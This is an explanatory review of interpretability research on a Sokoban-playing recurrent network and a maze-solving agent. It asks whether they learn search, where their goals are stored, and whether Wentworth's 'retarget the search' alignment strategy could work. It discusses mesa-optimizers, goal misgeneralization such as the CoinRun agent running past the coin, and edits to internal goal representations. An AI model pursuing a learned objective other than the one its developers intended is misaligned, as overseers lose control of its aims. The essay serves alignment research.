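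If extra thinking time helps the agent by letting it improve a stored plan, it should not help until the agent has learned to store one. Bush and colleagues tested this by saving a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They trained new probes for each copy, since what the probes must predict depends on how that copy behaves. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved with five thinking steps than without them.

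Copies with good plan representations gained reliably from the thinking steps, while copies with poor ones gained little. The ability to refine a plan during thinking steps also appeared at about the same point in training as these gains. This pattern is expected, but it is weaker evidence than an intervention, because many abilities improve together early in training and would correlate in the same way.

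Taufeeque and colleagues' network acquired most of its benefit from extra time within the first 70 million of its two billion training steps. The benefit grew slightly until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The researchers speculate that the network learned by itself when to take more time on medium levels, which would leave less for the experimenters' thinking steps to add. The decline may also have a simpler cause. The share of medium levels the network solved unaided rose from 47.9% at 100 million steps to 76.6% at the end, so fewer failures remained for extra time to fix.

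### Pacing

In normal play, the agent gets no extra steps to compute while the board stays fixed, and its version of Sokoban has no action for waiting, so it can gain time only by moving. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a loop at the start of a level without touching a box. They call this behavior pacing and each loop a cycle.

Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so a cycle lowers the total unless the extra time is useful. A small benefit would be enough. A two-step cycle loses 0.2 and finishing a level adds 10, so the cycle increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of finishing by more than two percentage points (ignoring the smaller rewards and the discount on later ones).

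The researchers recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels after merging overlapping ones. Most began within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete.

They also compared the plan at the start of cycles with the plan at other steps, matched for time since the level began. These figures come from hard levels.

| Measure | Cycles | Matched steps outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the decoded plan at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
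| Improvement in F1 score per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The agent therefore tends to pace when its plan is poor. The researchers also conclude that plans improve much faster during cycles, but a poor plan has more room to improve. The two rates are practically the same when measured as a share of that room. At the start of a cycle, the score is 48.9 points short of perfect, and an improvement of 0.96 points removes 2.0% of the shortfall. At the matched steps, the score is 31.9 points short, and an improvement of 0.60 points removes 1.9%.

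A step in a loop gives the network the same nine layers of computation as any other step, so there is no reason to expect it to be more productive. A loop helps by adding steps before the agent pushes a box, so pacing can still give the agent more time to plan.

Better evidence comes from giving the network time to compute without walking in cycles. When the researchers forced the agent to take six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps disappeared. In another test, they held the board still just as the agent was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as it had after the real cycle for 30 steps or more, the length of a typical solution. In most cases, then, the cycle's effect seems to come from the extra time rather than the walking.

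The researchers also trained new networks for 800 million steps in a version of the game with a waiting action (a "no-op"). The penalty for moving was still 0.1 per step, while the penalty for waiting ranged from 0.05 to 0.1, depending on the network. Agents waited more when the penalty for waiting was lower, but the total number of steps they spent waiting or walking in cycles stayed about the same or fell slightly. An agent that walked in cycles only because it was lost would have had no reason to switch to waiting. The networks' solve rates on medium levels ranged from 60% to 70%. The researchers call these results similar, but the difference is large enough that the networks may have differed in more than how they spent their time.

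The researchers concede that some cycles are probably accidental. The improvements inside and outside cycles overlap considerably, and the agent still walks in some loops even when waiting carries a smaller penalty. In one handmade level with two equally good paths to the only box, the agent walked three steps to the right, returned to its starting square and went left. Once the agent has made a level unsolvable, it also walks in circles until time runs out. These cycles can't help it solve the level, so the researchers tried to exclude them from the retraining experiment by not counting any cycles after the last time a box reached a target.

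The researchers describe pacing as "purposeful", but they did not find a stored decision to pace. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. They take this as a sign that the network does not represent being in a cycle. Perhaps the agent simply wanders while its plan is too incomplete to favour one direction consistently, and training never removed the habit because the extra time helped more than the delay hurt. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would explain both why pacing is useful and why the probe scored so low.

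### Larger boards

If the network applies the same procedure repeatedly, the procedure should also work on boards larger than those it trained on. The convolutional memory layers can process a board of any size, but the output network accepts only 10 × 10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the output network with small probes that read the next action at every square of the last layer. They combined these readings into a single choice and fitted the combination on 3,000 ordinary levels. They did not train the memory layers any further.

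The replacement was 77.9% accurate on medium levels, so the modified agent makes many moves that the original would not. The researchers tested it on a varied collection of levels that Borgar Porsteinsson published in 2009.

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides longer than 10 squares | 64 of 484 | 13% |
| One side longer than 10 squares | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Neither side longer than 10 squares | 221 of 486 | 45% |

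The largest levels the agent solved had three to four times as much area and as many boxes as the training levels. This shows that its procedure isn't tied to one board size, although it doesn't work reliably on large boards. The agent also failed more than half of the levels that would have fitted on its usual board, so size is not the only obstacle. It solved no levels in six of the collection's 23 sets, and the researchers themselves found some of the sets difficult.

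Most sets benefited from two to four thinking steps but not from more. One large level was an exception and needed 128.

#### Why long routes fail

The researchers then built levels of increasing size in which the agent must push boxes through zig-zag lanes. These levels are long but straightforward. The agent solved them up to 15 × 15 squares but failed at 16 × 16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps it had. On the larger boards, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the complete route.

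Taufeeque and colleagues later traced such failures to activations that fade as a route gets longer. In a 40 × 40 version of the level with the dead end described earlier, the plan could not grow beyond 10 to 15 squares. Training on 10 × 10 boards had never required the kernels to carry a signal further. Extra ticks don't help because they can't extend a route whose signal has already died out.

To strengthen the signal, the researchers used what they call weight steering, multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state (including the extension kernels) by a constant. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25 and the dead-end level at 40 × 40. Without steering, it had solved the dead-end level at 20 × 20 but failed at 30 × 30. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 success as 1.4, but according to the appendix, the plan got stuck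 in a loop at 1.4 and activations elsewhere on the board became chaotic.

The factor matters because its effect compounds at each square. Suppose each square passes 80% of its activation to the next (an invented figure). After 15 squares, 4% of the signal is left. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the rate to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the signal grows to more than five times its original strength over the same distance. The real network limits how large an activation can become, but signals that don't fade could still be too strong for the negative values at walls to remove.

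Weight steering is good evidence for the account of the kernels, because the researchers used that account to identify the fault and largely repaired it without retraining. It doesn't isolate the role of the extension kernels, since scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. Even with steering, the signal fades again on much larger levels.

### More time does not mean comparing plans

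These results support the view that the network works repeatedly on a stored plan, which improves in the process. They don't show that the network compares alternative plans by their value. The kernels' ordinary operation would lengthen routes, remove blocked ones and reduce premature pushes even without any estimate of how good each finished plan would be.

With more time to think, the agent does worse on some medium levels, and it fails one level from Porsteinsson's collection with 32 or more thinking steps that it solves with 16 or fewer. These losses count slightly against the idea that the agent compares plans, since a planner that kept the best plan it had found so far and judged plans accurately should not do worse with extra time. The evidence is weak, however, because poor estimates of value could cause the same losses.

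A more direct test used a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote most of both routes into the network's memory in advance, leaving each two squares short. The network completed both, but the longer route had the stronger activation when it connected and suppressed the shorter one. When the researchers left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two, the shorter route won. In this level, the network's choice depended on how soon and how strongly each route connected, not on how many pushes it would take. Further thinking steps would probably not correct such a bad choice, because the winning route keeps suppressing the other.

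## Is it search, and for what goal?

Researchers have given three different descriptions of what the DRC does. Bush and colleagues reported a "strong resemblance to parallelized bidirectional search" and took the way routes changed as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans. In their 2024 paper, revised in 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not search explicitly. In *Interpreting learned search*, they later agreed that the network performs bidirectional search and also called it a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function.

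The papers differ even though Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-authored all three and both papers by Taufeeque and colleagues examine the same network. The later of those two adds evidence from the network's kernels. The papers also set different standards. The 2024 definition requires choosing between competing plans by their value, but Bush and colleagues do not require this. *Interpreting learned search* lists four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic for choosing what to explore next, and a value function for choosing a plan at the end. The researchers match parts of the network to these components but concede that the first fits imperfectly, because the network treats each box separately.

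### Why the 2024 paper reported no search

Under the 2024 definition, the competing plans may be fragments, and the network may judge them by rules of thumb without predicting an exact board. Even with this leniency, Taufeeque and colleagues did not find rival plans stored at the same time or a mechanism for comparing them. They did see one plan replace another. In one level, their probe first showed the fourth box going down and right, but the agent later took a different route.

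The researchers also looked for a value attached to each plan. The network's critic outputs a single number, an estimate of the reward still to come, and they trained probes to predict it from the activations. Probes that read the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the critic's output, depending on the layer, while probes that read one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%. If the network stored a separate value for each candidate route, a single-square probe might give high readings along one route and low readings along another. The researchers looked for this pattern and found none.

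Another set of probes received only each channel's average over the board, which doesn't show where anything is, yet they explained 95.2% to 99.5% of the variation. Taufeeque and colleagues think such a probe indirectly counts the squares the agent will still step on, since this number almost determines the remaining reward. The whole-board probes may have relied on the same count.

The failed value probe is weak evidence against search. The critic gives a single estimate of how the whole level will go, however many routes the network compares. The network could compare two routes for a box by some other quantity, which a probe trained on the critic's output might miss. The result is mainly evidence against the network computing the critic's estimate separately for each plan.

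The other negative result comes from comparing the network with A*, the conventional search program that the researchers used to find optimal solutions. A* keeps a list of the board positions it has reached and always expands the one with the lowest g + h, where g is the number of steps so far and h is an estimate of the steps still needed. Here h was the sum of each box's distance to its nearest target, counted in horizontal and vertical squares. If the network searched in the same way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* expands more positions, but the researchers found only a weak correlation.

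A parallel search might not produce this correlation either. A* expands one position at a time, where a position is the location of the agent and all the boxes, so the number of positions it expands can grow very large when several boxes could move in many different orders. The DRC extends the routes of all the boxes at once. The time it needs should therefore depend more on the length of the routes than on the number of alternatives, which fits the finding that levels with longer solutions tend to need more thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues allow that the network might search with a different heuristic.

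### Two routes for the same box

In the later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues report rival plans, which the earlier paper had not found. In the level with two equally good routes, both routes are active at the same time until the winner-takes-all kernels suppress one. The network can therefore hold competing plans for the same box, at least in this level.

The 2024 probes were poorly suited to finding rival routes. The box probe gave one answer per square, so at the box's own square it could show "down" or "right" but not both. The researchers also trained it on the agent's later actions, so it learned to label squares that lay only on an abandoned route "never". Rival routes may also be short-lived. In the example, one direction had become dominant at the box's square by the end of the second step, and the probe's training data excluded the first five steps of every episode.

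The later paper's informal notes on individual channels contain more hints. They describe one second-layer channel as marking all possible paths to targets and "probably doing search" in the first steps. Another channel seems to carry alternative paths as well, and removing it led to slightly longer solutions on some levels. Many of the notes have question marks, so they are better read as leads than as results.

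The demonstration is narrow because its level has one box, one target and an exact tie. The parallel growth that Bush and colleagues describe is mostly the network extending several parts of one plan at once, such as the routes of different boxes, and these parts need not compete. It is therefore unclear how often the network holds rival routes for one box in ordinary levels.

| What search requires | Main evidence from the Sokoban network | Strength of the evidence |
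|---|---|---|
| It produces candidate plans | Routes grow from boxes and targets, and the network replaces a route that runs into a dead end | Strong |
| It holds several at once | Two routes for one box are active together, and both persist when the researchers remove the kernels that make them compete | Good, but from a handmade level with one box |
| It predicts their outcomes | The kernels encode where a push takes a box, and the network sometimes drops a route that would cut the agent off | Partial, because the kernels never represent a whole future board |
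| It scores them | Negative activation from walls weakens a blocked route, and reversing it keeps the route alive | Good for telling blocked routes from open ones, poor for length |
| It chooses by score | The stronger route suppresses the weaker one through identified kernels | Good that activation decides, weak that activation measures value |

It is hard to judge whether the network predicts outcomes. Bush and colleagues point out that box push directions are predictions of how the agent's actions will change the board, because they specify where the boxes will go. This is true of the plan the agent carries out, but search also requires predicted outcomes for the plans the network rejects, and the evidence for those is indirect. In the example where a pushed box would have cut the agent off from another box, the network may have dropped the route because it predicted this consequence.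 A learned rule against pushing boxes into certain corridors would have produced the same change.

The model-free agent's success at the game doesn't show that it predicts the outcomes of its actions, since even agents designed to predict outcomes can succeed without doing it well. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents with an explicit model that predicts the effects of actions. They used three simple control tasks, including one with a pole hinged to a moving cart. For each agent, they ran the model forward on a recorded series of actions and compared its predictions with the internal states that the agent computed from what really happened. Two of the agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high reward even when their predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps.

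### Is a route's activation its value?

In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the total reward that an agent can expect from a situation s:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, E means the average over what might happen, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Taufeeque and colleagues trained the network with γ = 0.97, so each step of delay made a reward worth 3% less. They argue that the path channels act as a value function, with activations that estimate how good a route is, because of the mechanisms described earlier. The extension kernels make the activation at the box's square depend on what lies further along the route, and the winner-takes-all kernels keep the direction with the strongest activation.

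The mechanisms have good support. Besides the dead-end level, Taufeeque and colleagues tested the spread of negative activation on 512 levels. They found moments when a planned square's activation fell by more than half in a single step after a neighbouring square's activation had become negative, then made the neighbour's activation positive. The planned square kept its strength in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative activation in short-term channels, such as competition between directions.

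These rates may slightly overstate the support for the explanation. Changing the neighbour from −2 to +2 removes a negative signal but also adds a positive one, which the extension kernels could spread to the planned square regardless of why that square had faded. Setting the neighbour to zero would have been a cleaner test. Still, the result for long-term channels shows that the effect is not limited to one handmade level.

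The conclusion is much less secure, because a route's activation does not reflect its length. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the path channels leave out the 0.1 penalty per step, and they call this difference from the training reward benign.

In the experiment described earlier, the network had a choice between a route of 7 squares and one of 13. With the step penalty and the discount, a proper value function would be about 8.5 for the short route and 6.5 for the long one. This assumes that the agent makes one move per square and that the last push earns 1 for the box and 10 for finishing the level. Most of the gap comes from receiving the final reward six steps later, and less than a quarter comes from the step penalty.

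But the network took the longer route when the researchers had filled in enough of it beforehand, even though this did not change the value of either route. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network favours a valid plan that is closer to reaching the target over a shorter one.

The edit put the network in a state it would rarely reach on its own, with most of a 13-square route in place while a 7-square alternative was still incomplete. In ordinary play, the time a route takes to connect is a reasonable proxy for its length.

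Some standard search programs also choose a route without comparing the lengths of complete routes. Breadth-first search explores a maze by checking all the squares one step from the entrance, then those two steps away, and so on. It returns the first route that reaches the exit, which is also the shortest. If a programmer gave one branch a head start, breadth-first search could return a longer route too. The longer-route experiment therefore counts against the claim that the DRC ranks routes by value, but not against the claim that it searches for them. Breadth-first search itself would be a doubtful case under the 2024 definition, so that definition is narrower than ordinary usage.

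The network probably contains the information needed to prefer shorter routes. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic computes its estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels, so the estimate would reflect the plan's length. But the critic's output is used only to guide training, not to choose moves. The path activations do help choose moves, but they are a poor estimate of reward.

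### A description without search

A sceptic could explain most of these findings without search. Activation spreads from boxes and targets, obstacles weaken it, and the strongest trail becomes the route. Water poured into a maze also reaches the exit by spreading wherever it can, without comparing plans. On this view, the network has learned local rules that suit Sokoban and usually produce good routes.

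Several of the network's failures fit this view. Its routes fade after 10 to 15 squares, and moving the agent by one square can change the plan for no good reason. Taufeeque and colleagues also show a level in which the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes onto the same target. They relate this failure to Sussman's anomaly, a planning problem in which a program that pursues its subgoals separately interferes with its own progress. A planner that checked the outcome of its whole plan should reject any plan that leaves a target empty. The network trained by Bush and colleagues did resolve conflicts over a target in several examples, so the failure is not universal among these agents.

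However, the comparison with water leaves out important parts of what the network does. After a route fails, the network removes it and lets an alternative grow. It also keeps a later push in a separate channel while an earlier one is still to come. Search programs do comparable things, and they also use heuristics to decide which possibilities to explore, so the network's reliance on heuristics doesn't show that it isn't searching.

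Both descriptions can be correct, because a search program also consists of simple steps. The practical question is whether the network can reject a route because of unfamiliar consequences. An experimenter could build levels with two routes that connect equally soon, one of which makes the level unsolvable in a way not seen in training. If the activation of the bad route reliably fell before the agent moved, learned rules about familiar patterns would be a less convincing explanation.

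The evidence so far supports the claim that the network searches for routes. It builds alternative routes for a box, drops those that run into obstacles and keeps one that connects. The evidence is too weak to show that it compares whole plans by their predicted reward.

### Where the goal is

If the network searches for routes, something must determine where they lead. The entity channels are the obvious candidates because they mainly mark targets. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict these channels' activations with an average correlation of 76.7% from the contents of the board and future moves together, and 70.7% from the board alone. The channels therefore mostly record what is on the board now. One of them marks boxes and targets that are still unsolved, which is close to a list of what remains to be done. In their notes, the researchers call another channel "very important" because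 removing it made a difference in 18 of 20 levels.

Removing a record of the targets should hurt the Sokoban network's performance whether or not that record is the goal. The maze-solver's cheese channels raise the same difficulty, but researchers at least showed that writing a false location into them redirects the agent. For the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues report how often edits to the path and next-action channels succeed, but not how often a false target in the entity channels attracts a box.

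In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to identify the target on which the agent would next place a box. The probe's F1 score was only 54.3 out of 100, and editing activations along its direction changed the agent's action as intended in only 4.6% of cases on average. The network may have no separate record of the target it is working towards, or it may store that record in a form that this edit can't change.

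The attraction to targets seems to be in the weights that start and stop routes at targets. The encoder feeds all three layers directly, so it can influence them without going through the entity channels. Together, these weights make the agent bring boxes to targets, but researchers have found no activation that represents the rule that boxes belong on targets.

In a program such as A*, a programmer can point to the line of code that checks whether every box is on a target, but nobody has identified such a check in the DRC. The agent's endless attempt to put two boxes on one target is what we would expect if the network mostly directs each box to a target separately, without checking that the whole arrangement solves the level.

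### What the mesa-optimizer label adds

When Hubinger and colleagues introduced the concept of a mesa-optimizer in 2019, there were no known examples. Von Oswald and colleagues later argued that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, optimize by fitting a linear regression to the examples in their input, which minimizes the regression's error. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this "hardly agentic behavior". They answer the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist "in the affirmative", because their Sokoban network acts in an environment and they can point to its planning process and its value function.

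Calling the procedure "search" draws attention to the fact that a network with no built-in planning algorithm, trained only by reward, learned to build and discard routes while it plays. Researchers have located many of the weights responsible.

Calling the network a mesa-optimizer implies more than the evidence supports. Hubinger's definition requires an explicitly represented objective. The path activations are at best scores for routes. The objective would be the standard that produces those scores, and in this network that standard is spread across the kernels that start, extend and stop routes. Taufeeque and colleagues call the activations analogous to a value function in most of the paper, but in the passage on mesa-optimizers they use stronger wording and refer to the network's "learned value function".

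In normal play, the network tends to choose short routes because the kernels complete them sooner. This preference comes from the search procedure and is missing from the path activations, so someone who took those activations to be the network's objective, or value function, would conclude that it has no preference about route length. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that, if language-model agents search internally, researchers will be able to find, audit and correct their goals. If those agents resemble the DRC in this respect, an audit of the value function alone would miss some of their preferences.

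## Do these results show retargetable search?

The Sokoban network builds and discards routes, and the maze-solver often heads for a location that researchers write into its cheese channels. Controlling an agent through its goal would require one network to have both a search process and a goal that an experimenter can replace. In 2022, alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed controlling advanced AI systems this way.

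### Wentworth's proposal

Wentworth calls his strategy "Just Retarget the Search". In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022), he makes two assumptions about the trained system:

- It has an internal concept for something that people would want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. He bases this on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of minds in the same environment arrive at much the same concepts.
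- It has developed a general-purpose search process, for the reasons that led Hubinger and colleagues to expect mesa-optimizers.

If both assumptions hold, researchers with good enough tools could find the concept and the search process, then rewire the search or set its input so that it looks for plans that serve the concept.

Retargeting the search is appealing because it would remove the inner alignment problem, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its developers chose. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is a small example. Developers would still have to choose a good objective (the outer alignment problem), and Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also thinks that researchers would probably have to build the target out of the system's own concepts, because they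 wouldn't find it ready-made, and that they would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting when it is only partly formed.

Some readers took "search" to mean listing complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Wentworth's follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), answers them by defining a general-purpose search process as one that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. His example is someone planning a trip to the grocery store, who first looks for a free hour in the calendar, then picks a shop near wherever they will be, and never compares whole trips. An observer evaluates consequences to check whether the process works, but the process itself need not evaluate them.

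This definition is looser than the one Taufeeque and colleagues used in 2024, which requires choosing between plans based on their value. The Sokoban network could therefore qualify even if it never compares whole plans. The range of goals is the harder condition for it to meet.

### Four places to intervene

Let x be the picture the agent receives, R(x) the network's internal record of what is where, G the goal, and S the process that turns the record and the goal into a plan:

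plan = S(R(x), G)

In Wentworth's sense, S is retargetable if it returns good plans for many different values of G. An experimenter can change the agent's behaviour at any of four places in this formula:

- Changing the scene means changing x, for example by moving the cheese. The network then works normally on a different maze.
- Changing the recorded location means leaving the picture alone and altering R(x), so that the network registers the cheese where there is none.
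- Replacing the goal means changing G while R(x) stays correct. An agent that registered the cheese in the right place and kept away from it would have a new goal.
- Changing the plan means overwriting the output of S, so that the agent takes a different route to the same end.

A replaced goal should carry over to new levels. If someone made the agent avoid cheese, it would then do so in every maze without further changes. A recorded location refers to one place in one picture, so the experimenter has to choose it again for each maze.

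The formula is only a way of sorting the experiments. A real network might not contain a separate G, because the goal can be built into S, as in the town where every signpost points to the station.

| Network | Intervention | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Moving the cheese in the picture | The scene |
| Maze | Setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, or inserting cheese channels from another maze | The recorded location of the cheese |
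| Maze | Subtracting the cheese vector | The recorded location, by mostly erasing it |
| Maze | Adding the top-right vector | Probably the recorded location of an attractive corner |
| Maze | Setting channel 121 to zero | The push towards one direction of movement |
| Sokoban | Adding or removing a wall during play | The scene |
| Sokoban | Making the activations at walls positive | How the planning process treats obstacles |
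| Sokoban | Removing the kernels that make directions compete, or strengthening the extension kernels | The planning process |
| Sokoban | Editing path channels, or adding a probe's directions | The plan |
| Sokoban | Editing next-action channels | The next move |

None of these interventions clearly replaces a goal. The closest is subtracting the cheese vector, after which the maze-solver tends to go to the top-right corner instead of the cheese. But training had already given the agent this tendency, and removing the cheese from the image has much the same effect. The edit also fails the carry-over test, since a cheese vector from one maze usually does nothing in another unless the cheese is in nearly the same place.

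### The maze-solver: a movable destination without a known search

Mini and colleagues describe the maze-solver's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Redundancy and distribution make it harder to apply Wentworth's method, which requires a place to write the new target. At least 11 channels encode the cheese's location, and undiscovered circuits probably do too. If only some of these copies are overwritten, the rest still encode the old location.

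By Wentworth's definition, the later layers of this network are arguably a retargetable process. Given a location, they produce moves that often lead there, in mazes the network was not trained on. However, this works well mainly for locations near the path to the top-right corner, and locations are the only type of goal the layers can be given.

The maze-solver may not be searching, since mazes without loops don't require search and nobody has found stored routes in its network. The results therefore show that researchers can partly redirect an agent by changing a location signal, even though they don't know how the agent uses it.

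Mini and colleagues set the input of a process they had not identified, so some control is possible without the second step of Wentworth's strategy, finding the search. Without that step, though, they had to try each destination to learn whether it would work.

### The Sokoban network: a planning process with an untested target

In one sense, the Sokoban network is much more retargetable than the maze-solver, because moving the targets on the board makes it produce a plan for the new arrangement. Four targets can be placed in an 8 × 8 area in 635,376 ways, ignoring walls. Training levels put the targets in many different places, and the network solves nearly all new levels of ordinary difficulty.

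Drawing new targets changes the scene but not the goal, which is still to get boxes onto marked squares. Retargeting in Wentworth's sense would mean setting the boxes' destination inside the network, or making the same process pursue a different goal, such as clearing all boxes off the targets.

When Taufeeque and colleagues write a different direction into a path channel, the box or the agent goes another way, but the network still works towards the same targets. These edits therefore don't show that its search can be retargeted. In their 2024 experiments, the network usually formed a better plan for the same targets once the editing stopped.

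The corridor experiment by Bush and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their edits helped the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, so the edited plans served the goal the agent already had.

Researchers have thus carried out different parts of Wentworth's strategy on the two networks. In the maze-solver, they have found and changed a destination signal, but they have not found a search. In the Sokoban network, they have found much of the planning process and eight channels that mostly record where the targets and other objects are, but they have not reported using those channels to give the process a new destination.

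### A test with a false target

An experimenter could try to fill this gap by making the Sokoban network treat an empty square as a target. Neither research group reports trying this. The closest attempt was the 2024 edit along a probe for which of the real targets came next, and that edit rarely had the intended effect.

A test could run as follows:

1. Take a set of levels and, in each, pick one target at square A and an empty floor square B. Use a conventional search program to confirm that the level would still be solvable with the target at B.
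2. Run two copies of the network side by side. The main copy sees the true board. The helper copy sees a board on which the target is at B, with the boxes and the agent in the same positions as on the true board.
3. Each time the network updates the eight entity channels, overwrite those of the main copy with those of the helper. The main copy chooses all the moves.
4. Count the level as solved when boxes stand on B and on the three unchanged targets at the same time.
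5. Compare the share of levels solved with the share the network solves when the target really is at B.

The helper copy is needed because a fixed edit would soon go out of date. The picture shows a box on a target differently from a box on plain floor, so a box that reached B would still appear misplaced in the main copy's input, but the helper's channels would register it as being on a target.

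The experimenter would also need two controls. Overwriting eight of the 21 unlabelled channels in the same way would show how much any such disturbance changes. The entity channels carry a little information about future moves, so copying them might pass on part of the helper's plan. To rule this out, the experimenter could write a typical target pattern into the channels by hand, much as Mini and colleagues did for the cheese.

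The main obstacle is the encoder, which sends information about the picture straight to the path channels in all three layers, so the main copy would still start routes at A. Taufeeque and colleagues show that the encoder is linear up to the gates, so changing everything it contributes would have exactly the same effect as repainting the board, and the experiment would show nothing new. It would be informative if it measured how small an edit is enough to redirect the routes.

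If overwriting the entity channels alone solved nearly as many levels as moving the target, the network would have a compact record of its targets that its planning process uses, and an experimenter could specify any arrangement of boxes by overwriting that record. If boxes kept going to A until the experimenter also changed the encoder's contributions, the planning process would be drawing on the picture for the targets in many places, with no single record to overwrite. This second outcome is rather likely because the network has kernels that start routes at targets.

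Even a complete success would change only a recorded location, because the network would still put boxes on what it represents as targets. To test whether the goal is replaceable, researchers would need a network with more than one goal. They could train one on boards with red and blue targets, where a cue in the picture shows which colour counts. They would then look for an edit that switches the colour the network plans for without changing the cue or any recorded location. If one fixed edit did this on every level, the network would have a replaceable goal and a planning process that uses it.

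### Will trained systems contain such a search?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted the assumption about search. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he called it a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported by fairly weak arguments. He also thought that search takes too much computation. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten plans, or a million, and choose the best, but then most of the work is coming up with those plans, and changing the criterion for choosing among them may achieve little.

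The Sokoban network illustrates his point. In the level with two equally good routes, both run from the box to the target. An experimenter with full control of the winner-takes-all kernels could choose which route the box takes, but could not send it to a different destination. That would require changing the kernels that start and extend the routes.

Wentworth gives two reasons to expect a general process anyway. Training tends to favour compact solutions, and one procedure that handles many problems takes up less of a network than a separate rule for each. Planning also often involves splitting a problem into smaller ones. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. The planner can reuse a process that accepts any destination for each part.

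The Sokoban network supports the argument from compactness only weakly, because its convolutional architecture forces it to apply the same few kernels to every box and every square. Better evidence would come from a network that learned a shared procedure even though it could have learned separate rules for different parts of the board.

Shah and Wentworth also found they had been imagining different systems. Shah pictured one large search for one goal, which training would fill with shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth pictured a system that repeatedly calls a search procedure for different subproblems. Shah asked what retargeting would mean in such a system, since some other part of it must choose the subproblems. Wentworth answered that researchers should replace only the goal of the outermost search and let it set its own subproblems as before. Shah found this design plausible and saw no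 strong reason why retargeting would fail in it, but he still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

### Shortcuts that serve only one goal

Even if a system searches, its heuristics may help with only one goal. Shah made this objection about A*. If the goal changes, the estimate of the remaining distance to it must change too, and it is unclear how researchers would find a new estimate for something as complicated as human values.

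Wentworth replied that a general method can produce heuristics. The method drops some of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the answer to guide work on the full problem. The estimate that Taufeeque and colleagues gave their A* program is an example. If a box is three squares to the left of a target and two below it, the estimate is five pushes, which would be correct on an empty board where the agent could always get behind the box. When the target moves, the same rule gives a new estimate without further work. Wentworth also argued that heuristics usually depend on the environment more than on the goal. For example, it helps a person with little free time to check their calendar first, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday.

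Another commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* illustrated the objection with Stockfish, a chess program. Stockfish combines a retargetable search with heuristics that estimate whether a move is likely to win. If someone retargeted the search to keep as many pawns as possible, those heuristics would no longer help, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably take a new learning process. The commenter expects such heuristics to multiply a system's speed, so a retargeted system might be far behind one that kept its original goal.

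The thread contains three replies. The first is that AI systems with very specialised heuristics won't be the general ones that pose most of the danger. The second is that inefficiency would be acceptable in a retargeted system if researchers retargeted all the relevant systems, since none would then have to compete with an unmodified rival. The commenter who raised Stockfish was not persuaded, and thought even moderate competition would matter. The third is that learning what a search aims at would be valuable even if nobody could change it, because developers could retrain the system until it aimed at the right thing. This last reply seems the strongest to me, since it doesn't depend on the heuristics.

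The mixture of general and specialised parts is partly visible in the Sokoban network. The extension kernels encode how a box moves when pushed, which would be useful for any goal that involves moving boxes, while the kernels that start routes at targets serve one goal. The network's avoidance of deadlocks is somewhere in between. A box in a corner is stuck whatever the goal, but avoiding corners would make the network worse if the goal were to push every box into one. How much of the network's skill would survive a change of goal therefore has to be measured. The red and blue targets would test this only mildly, because both colours require the same kind of pushing.

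### Concepts that are hard to point at

The cheese and the targets are visible objects in definite places. Wentworth's method would need concepts like "what the user intends", and the small networks provide no evidence about those. He concedes that some targets may be hard to express in a system's internal terms, and guesses that user intention would be easier to express than human values.

A critic of his later research plans thinks the problem is deeper, because a mind's values are spread messily throughout it and are not cleanly separate from its understanding. The critic imagines trying to edit a person so that they prove the Riemann hypothesis and then print the proof on every planet in the galaxy. After a century of research, it might be possible to make someone work on a mathematical problem for ten minutes. But their habits, principles and other wishes would then take over again,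 and no small edit would make them pursue the new project for life.

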